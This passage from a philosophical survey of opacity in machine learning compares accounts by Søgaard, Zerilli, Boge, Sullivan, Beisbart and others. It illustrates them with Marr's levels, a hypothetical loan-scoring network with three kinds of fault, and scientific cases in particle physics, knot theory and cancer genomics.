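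Søgaard also seems to apply a stricter standard to inference than to training. He accepts a frequency as an explanation of a Naive Bayes parameter, even though it may summarise a million reviews, too many for anyone to read. It is unclear why he would not then accept "the positive words outweighed the negative ones" as an explanation of the verdict on one very long review.

Søgaard also compares networks with people. A doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows might start to treat bushy eyebrows as a symptom. She might not realise she was doing this, and she might have forgotten the patients. Nobody can print out her reasoning or recover her full history. Søgaard concludes that, in practice, networks are less opaque than people, and even says that "in a sense" they are not opaque at all.

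### Whether size is the cause

Some very large models are easy to explain. A balanced binary decision tree can contain 1,048,575 questions but use only 20 of them to classify any input, and a person could read those 20 in a minute. One sentence would also explain every result of a model that counts a million votes, each with a weight of 1, and outputs the majority.

Søgaard might reply that his definition concerns why a model gives its outputs *in general*, and that nobody could take in the whole tree. That reply works for the tree but not for the votes. Large networks seem to be hard to explain because they lack a short, accurate description, as in Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression. Size makes such a description harder to find but does not rule it out. The networks that add by rotating around a circle have many weights, yet Nanda and colleagues found a short account of how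 they work, though they needed experiments and mathematical analysis to do so. If such work counts as inspection, size alone does not make a network inference-opaque. Otherwise, a network can be inference-opaque by definition even when people understand it very well.

Søgaard's proposed remedy also suggests that size is not the only cause of opacity. He recommends summarising a network with a smaller model, and accepts a trade-off between brevity and faithfulness. Engineers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000. But he also notes that much smaller models can often reproduce what very large ones do. Where they can, the extra weights did not make the behaviour hard to understand.

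Søgaard goes further and suggests that no small model is inference-opaque. The network in which Méloux and colleagues found thousands of candidate algorithms for "exclusive or" challenges this hypothesis, since it had only 18 weights, not counting constants. Anyone can trace its arithmetic, but the network is opaque if explaining an output requires naming the algorithm. The hypothesis may also become impossible to refute, because Søgaard attributes the difficulty of both long chains of nonlinear rules and complicated internal variables to size, and every difficult model might then count as large in some respect.

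### Models that people can inspect but not grasp

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, divides inference-opacity differently, by the kind of access a system gives to a trained expert:

- A *tractable* system is one whose steps anyone can calculate. All technical systems are tractable.
- An *intelligible* system is one that an expert can inspect part by part.
- A *fathomable* system is one that a person can contemplate all at once.

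Zerilli counts simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, as intelligible, fathomable and tractable. He counts long lists of rules and random forests, which combine many decision trees, as intelligible but not fathomable. Deep networks, like human beings, are only tractable in his classification. He likens these networks to the problems for which Marr thought there might be only a Type 2 theory.

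Zerilli uses linearity to draw these distinctions. A linear model with few inputs is fathomable, and one with many inputs is still intelligible. Søgaard objects with a small decision tree that outputs "confident" if a Naive Bayes model gives a probability above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. Because the tree is nonlinear, he takes Zerilli's account to imply that it is unintelligible, which would be absurd. He adds that programmers can translate deep networks into decision trees, so it is hard to see why people could inspect one but not the other.

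The first objection is partly mistaken, because Zerilli says that linearity is enough for intelligibility, not that it is necessary, and he counts random forests as intelligible although they are nonlinear. But he still has to explain why forests are intelligible and networks are not. The best candidate for an explanation is his remark that people cannot disentangle the effects of many interacting inputs. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a linear model needs 20 weights, and each input has the same effect whatever the others are. If every combination of inputs could have its own effect, there would be 1,048,576 effects to consider.

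Nonlinearity can therefore make a model with few inputs much harder to understand, and Søgaard could miss this by adding properties one at a time. He considers the objection that deep networks are opaque because they have all five properties at once. He replies that some deep networks lack one or more of them, and that online random forests are large, incremental and instrumental but usually count as inference-transparent. The second point is a problem for his own view, because if large forests are transparent, size is not enough for opacity.

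### How a network learned and what it learned

In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished *how-opacity*, which concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, from *what-opacity*, which concerns what it learned from the data. Søgaard calls this distinction loosely related to his own.

Boge's main examples come from particle physics. In 2014 Baldi and colleagues trained several kinds of program to find signs of new particles in simulated collisions. Some of the inputs were close to the detector's readings, such as a particle's momentum. Others were quantities that physicists had calculated from those readings, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. Shallow networks and decision trees did much better with the calculated quantities, but a deep network gained little from them. Baldi and colleagues concluded that it had learned the information in those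 quantities from the other inputs. They could recognise this because they already knew which quantities mattered. Physicists who used a network to look for something entirely new might not know what it had learned.

To show that the two kinds of opacity are independent, Boge cites research that reduces one without the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer carried about the input and the desired output during training. They used artificial patterns of dots, so they learned about training without learning about anything the patterns might represent. Chang and colleagues reweighted simulated collisions so that a particle's mass no longer helped to identify it. In one version of the task, the network then did no better than chance, which showed that it had been relying on mass. They learned this without studying how the network was trained.

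Boge thinks what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Computer simulations can be how-opaque, but their programmers begin with a description of what they want to simulate, so there is no hidden discovery to identify. Søgaard replies that if Boge is right, what-opacity cannot be the same as inference-opacity, because people commonly attribute inference-opacity to other learning methods too, but he does not say how the two would differ.

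Unlike inference-opacity, what-opacity is partly about the world. The physicists wanted to know which feature of the collisions the network was tracking, which is a functional question, while Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity concerns the algorithm. What-opacity isn't unique to deep networks, though, because any method that finds patterns nobody described in advance could leave its users wondering what it had found. The results of Baldi and colleagues suggest that deep networks find more of these patterns than the other methods they tested, which is a difference of degree.

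### Why training is hard to predict

Duede and Davey find "nothing mysterious or opaque" about how people train networks. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that researchers can know the whole training procedure and still not understand what happens during training. They call this *learning opacity*. It is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity because it also includes surprising patterns across many training runs, such as networks that fit the errors in their training data perfectly but still do well on new data.

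They compare training with complex systems such as the weather and animal populations, and identify three properties that make both hard to understand.

*Sensitive dependence on initial conditions* means that a small change at the start can make a large difference later. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a formula that biologists use for the size of a population, *xₙ₊₁* = 4*xₙ*(1 − *xₙ*). Starting from 0.51, the formula gives about 0.530 after ten steps, but starting from 0.52, it gives about 0.996.

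The method of choosing a neural network's random starting weights can affect how well it learns. Glorot and Bengio found that changing only the range of those weights could change a network's error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. Kaiming He and colleagues compared two networks that differed in the spread of their starting weights, and only one learned the task.

This example is weaker than the population example, because changing the range alters every weight at once. Some of the effects are also predictable. If each of 30 layers halves the signal, the final output is about a billionth of the original, and an engineer can calculate that before training. Stein and Raidl are more convincing when they say that engineers have few principles for choosing starting weights and often have to guess.

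*Feedback* occurs because the update to each weight depends on the others. If *ε* is the size of the steps and *L* is the error, the rule for weight *wᵢ* is:

*wᵢ* (new) = *wᵢ* (old) − *ε* × (slope of *L* with respect to *wᵢ*)

Suppose a network's output is *w₁* × *w₂*, the target is 1, and *L* is the square of the difference. The slope for *w₁* is −2(1 − *w₁w₂*)*w₂*. If *w₁* is 1 and *w₂* is 0.5, the slope is −0.5 and *w₁* goes up. If *w₂* is 2 instead, the slope is 4 and *w₁* goes down. Each update changes the slopes for the next one. Stein and Raidl suggest this may be why nobody has a manageable theory of how individual weights develop in realistic networks. Researchers have to run experiments instead, which have their own problems, such as vague concepts and designs that favour the result the researchers want.

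*Context sensitivity* means that the training data and their order affect the outcome. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switching to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it did on new shapes depended on when they made the switch. Koh and Liang changed one training image too slightly for people to notice, and the trained network's predictions flipped for 16 of 30 test images. They designed the change to have this effect, so the result does not show that ordinary small differences matter as much.

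Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity does not come from limited access or human cognitive limits, and that some of it may be irreducible because removing the properties that cause it would change how networks learn. Their evidence best supports the more modest claim that researchers often cannot predict the result of training. A full record of a training run helps them reconstruct that run but not predict the next one. Researchers may still be able to understand a trained network whose training they could not predict. Zhong and colleagues, for example, examined their networks and identified the different methods the networks used for addition.

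### Marr's levels applied to training

Marr's levels also apply to training. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) illustrates this with Deep Q-Networks (DQN), a method for training programs to play Atari games from screen images.

At the functional level, the goal is to choose the actions that earn the most points. At the algorithmic level, DQN uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Suppose an action earns 1 point and leads to a position where the best next action is worth 10. If future points count for 10% less, the estimate for the first action moves towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. SARSA, an alternative, uses the value of the next action the program actually takes. If that action is worth only 4, the estimate moves towards 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. At the implementation level, Hamrick and Mohamed place the design of the network and the software around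 it.

They use the levels to clarify a complaint that DQN does not really know what a paddle is in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The complaint could be about the goal, since the program earns points for playing well and not for discovering objects. It could also be about the implementation, if this type of network is bad at representing separate objects. Neither analysis covers the possibility that a particular trained network might represent the paddle anyway, and researchers would have to examine the network to find out.

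Hamrick and Mohamed analyse the network inside DQN separately. Its function is to turn images into compact descriptions that stay the same when objects move. Its algorithm is convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and its implementation is the hardware that does this. These three descriptions cover only what the engineers designed, so they leave out what the trained weights detect.

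Including what the network learned gives a grid of six cells. For a DQN that plays Breakout, they are:

| Level | Training | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Find weights that predict how many points each action will lead to, because good predictions make good play possible | The values the network gives to actions on each screen, and whether they track the ball and paddle or something else |
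| Algorithmic | Q-learning | The steps from pixels to values, which might include estimating where the ball will land |
| Implementation | The training code and the chips that run it | The weights and activations that carry out those steps, and the chips that run the network |

Inference-opacity belongs in the algorithmic cell for the trained network, and Boge's what-opacity belongs mostly in the functional cell above it. Training-opacity does not fit into any one cell, because an engineer could fill in the whole training column and still not know how a particular run produced the network's weights.

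The implementation of training can also affect what the network learns. DQN stores past moves in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Hamrick and Mohamed count the buffer as implementation, but it changes the order of the examples, which can change the final weights. Anyone explaining those weights may therefore have to treat the buffer as part of the learning algorithm.

Opacity of inference and opacity of training are also harder to separate for DQN than for an image classifier. The partly trained network helps choose the program's moves, and those moves determine which examples it learns from next. To explain why the network ended up with its weights, a researcher may need to know how earlier versions of it played.

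## Which distinctions make a difference to explanation

Applying Marr's three levels to both training and the trained network gives six things that someone might not know about a system, and philosophers have proposed many further divisions. A distinction between two kinds of opacity is worth drawing if removing one kind and leaving the other would change which why-questions someone can answer, or which repair is right.

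Some distinctions make no difference to explanation. Suppose a bank has two versions of a loan program, one in Python and one in C, and the two always agree on an applicant's score. Finding out which one the bank used will not explain a refusal or help anyone reverse it.

### One refusal, three possible faults

Suppose Zednik's loan program gives each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant who was born abroad and earns £32,000 scores 0.6. Any of these faults could be responsible:

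1. The bank used to charge customers born abroad higher interest, and more of them fell behind with their repayments. From these records, the network learned to add 0.2 to the score of anyone born abroad.
2. Two units lower the scores of people who have an income. One responds to incomes below £30,000 and the other to incomes above £34,000, so the network treats someone on £32,000 as if she earned nothing. On £28,000 or £36,000, she would score 0.4.
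3. Engineers rounded the network's weights to one decimal place to save memory. For this applicant, the last step adds weights of 0.16, 0.17 and 0.16, which come to 0.49. After rounding, each weight is 0.2 and the total is 0.6.

| Fault | How to find it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Link with birthplace | Change only the birthplace on her record | Retrain on records that the old interest rates did not distort |
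| Gap in incomes | Change only her income, in small steps | Train on more people in the gap, or correct the two units |
| Rounded weights | Score the same record with the original weights | Restore the original weights, or round them less |

The faults need different repairs. Restoring the original weights would not affect the link with birthplace. Training on more of the bank's old records might close the gap in incomes, but it would also reinforce that link.

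Each kind of knowledge also leaves questions open. A complete list of the program's scores would show that they jump between £30,000 and £34,000, but not which units cause the jump. An engineer who understood every step could find the one that adds 0.2 for birthplace, but unless she knew about the old interest rates, she might think it reflected a real difference between borrowers. Someone who had studied only the original weights would expect the bank to accept the applicant.

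These explanations are easier to sort by level than the faults are. All three faults change the program's function, since each changes a score. Rounding is an implementation fault if the procedure is "weigh the evidence and add it up", but if the procedure includes the exact weights, rounding changes the procedure too.

### Explaining the network or explaining the world

The question of why this applicant scored 0.6 is about the program, while the question of why some borrowers fall behind is about the world, though someone might hope to use the program to answer it. The gap in incomes could fully explain the score, but it has nothing to do with why people fall behind.

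Philosophers who disagree about whether opacity matters are often asking different questions. Creel mostly discusses people who want to know why a program gave a certain result. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks whether scientists have to understand a model before they can use it to understand a phenomenon. She argues that the understanding a model gives is limited mainly by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and not by the model's complexity or opacity.

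Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours moves if two match (25%) and stays if three do (37.5%). After enough moves, the board separates into clusters, although no coin needs a majority of its own kind around it. Schelling wanted to know whether people's preferences alone could segregate a neighbourhood, without institutional racism, and the model suggests that they could.

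One can learn this from the model without knowing how a particular version of it works. Schelling used coins, and later researchers have used many kinds of software. The order of the moves can even be random, because the explanation depends on the overall pattern and not on where any one coin went. Sullivan makes the same point about factorials. To calculate 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, one program keeps a running product, while another sets up the whole chain of multiplications before working any of them out. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials can ignore the difference unless it changes the results or her question is about the program itself.

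But even complete knowledge of Schelling's model would not explain why actual cities are segregated. That takes evidence that people move house because of such preferences, and Sullivan says that limited evidence of this appeared only in the early 1990s. Until then, the model explained how segregation could happen (a *how-possibly* explanation), but not how it actually happens (a *how-actually* explanation).

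Sullivan accepts that a model can be too opaque to use in an explanation. A person who knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out could not use the model to explain segregation. She thinks deep networks are less opaque than this, because engineers know how they trained them and can use tools such as heatmaps to find out roughly what the networks respond to.

### Three equally opaque networks

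Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque.

One network detects melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a mole needs a biopsy. It is unreliable on darker skin because its training photographs mostly showed white skin. Sullivan thinks this limits the understanding the network gives but doesn't eliminate it.

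The neural network Deep Patient learned from the medical records of more than 700,000 people and predicts 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Deep Patient shows that records can predict these diseases and suggests correlations to investigate, but it does not yet explain why anyone falls ill.

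The third network judged whether white Americans were gay or straight from their photographs on dating websites. With five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers, Wang and Kosinski, took this as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormones that act before birth and also affect the face. But many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, and other research counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

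Comparing the three networks gives good evidence that link uncertainty matters. It can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three are equally opaque. That would take a case in which the evidence stays the same and the opacity varies. Schelling's model comes close, but it hides only the software and the individual moves, not the rule about neighbours. In a deep network, usually nobody knows what corresponds to that rule.

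Link uncertainty also overlaps with functional opacity. Critics could object to the photograph-judging network only because someone had found out that it responded to grooming. Whether a model has the right link to the world is much like Zednik's why-question, which asks whether a program's function corresponds to a regularity outside the program. Sullivan's argument therefore works better as a ranking of kinds of opacity than as a dismissal of opacity. Functional opacity usually hinders explanation of the world more than not knowing how the code works.

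### Accurate predictions without an explanation

Claus Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, replies that a network can have a well-supported link to the world and still explain nothing. On his account, to understand why a trained network's prediction is true, scientists need an explanation that is at least roughly correct, a good reason to accept it, and the ability to use it, for instance to work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

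His main example is weather forecasting. In 2021 Weyn and colleagues trained networks on past weather with almost no meteorological theory, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Beisbart rewrites such a forecast as an argument:

1. The temperature, pressure and so on now have these values.
2. Later values depend on earlier ones in the way the network's function specifies.
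3. Therefore, the temperature, pressure and so on will have those values tomorrow.

The second premise may be true, but it doesn't mention a law, a cause or a mechanism. Forecasters who use a conventional weather simulation can replace it with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They cannot follow all the steps of that simulation either, so it is also opaque in Humphreys' sense, but they know which laws it contains. Beisbart concludes that scientists lack a higher-level description of the network in terms of the weather. This distinction passes the test because someone who knew that the network had learned the laws of fluid motion could begin to explain a storm, which they could not do just by following every multiplication.

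Researchers have found a law inside a network at least once. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the orbits of the planets and showed that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws and designed the network with connections that stood for forces between pairs of bodies.

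Sullivan does consider how-actually explanations, and complains that Deep Patient cannot yet provide them, so Beisbart is less convincing when he says she ignores them. She could also answer his main objection by saying that accurate forecasts are the wrong kind of evidence. In Schelling's case, the missing evidence was about what causes people to move, so a well-supported link should be a link to causes. But then scientists would need to know which causes a network has picked up before they could look for evidence about them, and they often can't find that out while the network remains opaque.

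Neither of them thinks that scientists must always look inside the model. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) ran a machine-learning model of the climate with and without the warming influence of human activity, and it reproduced the observed rise in temperature only when that influence was included. Beisbart accepts that such experiments can identify a cause if the model is accurate and no other cause changes at the same time. The experiments require only the model's inputs and outputs. They do not reveal how the cause works, but climate scientists already knew the mechanism in this case.

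### Networks that supply a hint

A network's opacity may also be harmless when nobody relies on its output as evidence. Duede uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, in which people come up with ideas, and the *context of justification*, in which they show that the ideas are right. He argues that opacity causes trouble mainly in the context of justification.

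In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected that two kinds of property of knots were related, one geometric and one algebraic. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably a relationship to find. The mathematicians then measured which inputs affected the network's accuracy most, and three stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it related to the signature. They found counterexamples to their guess, revised it and proved the result:

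|2 × signature − slope| ≤ *c* × volume × (injectivity radius)⁻³

Here *c* is a constant, and the volume and injectivity radius are two other geometric properties of the knot. The network does not appear in the proof, so the theorem is equally well established whether or not anyone understands the network.

Duede's other example is a network that predicts where aftershocks will occur. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. The geophysicists could add these quantities to their theory and test it in the usual ways without finding out whether the network represented them.

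These cases differ from the imaginary network that judged whether maps were four-colourable, where the network's verdict was the only evidence. But opacity was still somewhat relevant to the discoveries, because the mathematicians had to learn which inputs mattered. Duede points out that they could have tried different combinations of inputs instead of measuring their influence, but that would have been another way of learning about the network's function. They could safely ignore how the network computed that function.

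### Explanations that leave detail out

A person who wants to know why a network rejected a loan application may not need to know its whole procedure. LIME fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour near one case, which leaves out nearly all of the procedure. Critics such as Babic and colleagues (2021) call such explanations rationalisations, because the simple model works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different output.

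Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that the same is true of many good scientific models. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules did not attract one another. The more complicated van der Waals equation accounts for this attraction, but students still learn something about real gases from the simpler law. Biologists have used a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. Such false assumptions, called idealizations, make a model simple enough to grasp and draw attention to the causes that matter. LIME does something similar when it gives an unimportant feature a weight of zero.

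It can also give a weight of zero to the wrong feature. Suppose the gap in incomes caused the refusal in the loan example. LIME might try the applicant's record with incomes of £28,000, £32,000 and £36,000, which score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The best straight line through these points is flat, so income seems to make no difference, although it is the only reason for the refusal. If the three points count equally, the line puts her score at about 0.47, so the simple model would accept her. Anyone who compared the simple model with the program would notice the mismatch, and Fleisher says that LIME warns its users when it cannot find a good match. Physicists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know when it fails, and users of LIME need to know when their simple models fail.

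Fleisher also requires that an explanation given to an applicant be true. If the bank tells her that her income was too low when the real reason was her birthplace, it has not respected her right to an explanation. Under his argument, a true explanation can still omit most of the steps that led to the decision.

### When something goes wrong

The need to find faults is the strongest argument for finer distinctions. Creel values transparency partly because it helps people find artifacts, which are results that a system's designers did not expect or want. Scientists can often check a computer's result only with another computation. At the Large Hadron Collider, detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100. Some physicists called a plan to use deep learning to choose which collisions to keep "a nightmare". If the network discarded the wrong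 collisions, nobody could go back and examine them.

Creel accepts that nobody can make every complex system fully transparent, and recommends choosing the form of transparency that suits the task. The test supports her recommendation, but also suggests dividing one of her forms, run transparency, further. It covers both bits flipped by cosmic rays and arrest records distorted by biased policing, and better circuits would help only with the flipped bits.

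Some repairs do not require detailed knowledge of a network's internals. Engineers could retrain the network that associated dumbbells with arms, for example, without finding out which units responded to arms.

Opacity can be harmless or harmful in black hole research. Doboszewski and Elder think that astronomers could safely use an opaque network to turn telescope data into images, as long as they can check the images against those from other methods. They are more worried about the simulations used to interpret images of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers tested these simulations against 11 facts about it, and none matched them all. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when astronomers ran it for longer. Nobody can say with confidence which features of the simulations explain their successes and failures, so nobody knows which assumption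 to change. Networks that learn from these simulations will have the same problem.

Opacity is therefore easier to tolerate while a system works and people can check its results independently. Once the system fails, they need to know enough about it to tell one fault from another.

### Explaining cancer and classifying it

Whether a distinction matters can also depend on scientists' goals. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) says that scientists control a method to the extent that they can check that it meets the standards of their field and follow how it reached its result. He argues that the opacity of a network's internal representations reduces this control for some goals and not for others.

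Ratti's example is cancer genomics. Biologists who want a *mechanistic explanation* of a cancer have to identify the parts involved, such as genes and proteins, and describe how their activities together produce the disease. To get such an explanation from a network, they would have to match its parts and the relations between them to biological ones. Networks tend to perform better with more input features, but the additional features make the matching harder. Ratti calls it impossible, but an argument from size shows only that it is very difficult.

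Biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types. They can do this without knowing what a network's internal states represent, by checking whether its groups agree with clinical and laboratory measurements. Removing that opacity would still help to explain cancer.

Ratti also warns that if networks are good at classification and poor at explanation, biologists who rely on them may start to pursue classification instead of explanation. A biologist could then truthfully say that a network's opacity does not harm her current work, even though the opacity is part of why she is doing it.

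### Divisions that do not follow the levels

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object that Creel's division concentrates on a system's inner workings, while many users want to know something else. They propose three main kinds of opacity:

| Kind | What is missing | Subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| Access opacity | Knowledge of how the system is built and how it works | Training data, training procedure, learned model |
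| Link opacity | Information from the system that would explain the phenomenon it models | Causes, mechanisms, laws |
| Semantic opacity | An interpretation of what the system stores and does | Content, inferences |

Access opacity also has levels. Facchini and Termine list five levels of description for both the training procedure and the learned model, from a general statement of the functions a system computes down to its physical execution on hardware.

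Link opacity concerns, in part, whether the regularity that a function tracks is causal. Marr's levels leave this out, because his why-question doesn't cover it. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a simple decision tree as unhelpful as a deep network, because neither describes the mechanism. Similarly, a loan program might have one rule, "refuse anyone from this postcode". The program is transparent at every level, and people there may fall behind on repayments more often, but the rule doesn't explain why.

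It is less clear that this counts as opacity. If opacity is ignorance of the elements that explain what a system does, the postcode rule is not opaque, because there is nothing more in it to know. It is uninformative about the world. Facchini and Termine attribute the limitation to machine-learning systems' inability to form hypotheses that go beyond their data. This fairly describes a program that only classifies genomes, but a language model can propose a mechanism in words, though the proposal may be wrong.

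Semantic opacity is closer to Marr's levels, because his algorithmic level already includes what a system's states represent. Separating it from access opacity is still useful, because an engineer can have access to every step of a forward pass and lack only knowledge of what the steps represent.

In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) collects statements by scientists and commentators about the opacity of machine learning, such as that researchers struggle to predict what a model will do. He asks whether opacity in Humphreys' sense explains these difficulties. He concludes that it is only part of the cause, and that another part is the lack of informative higher-level descriptions. He leaves open whether "opacity" should be a general term for all the difficulties or the name of the one problem that does most to explain them.

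Marr's levels classify what someone doesn't know, but not why they don't know it. Two engineers might be unable to predict a network's answers for different reasons. One can't do the arithmetic for a particular input by hand, but she can get the answer by running the network. The other wants to know how the network will behave on kinds of input that nobody has tried, so she needs a description of what it does.
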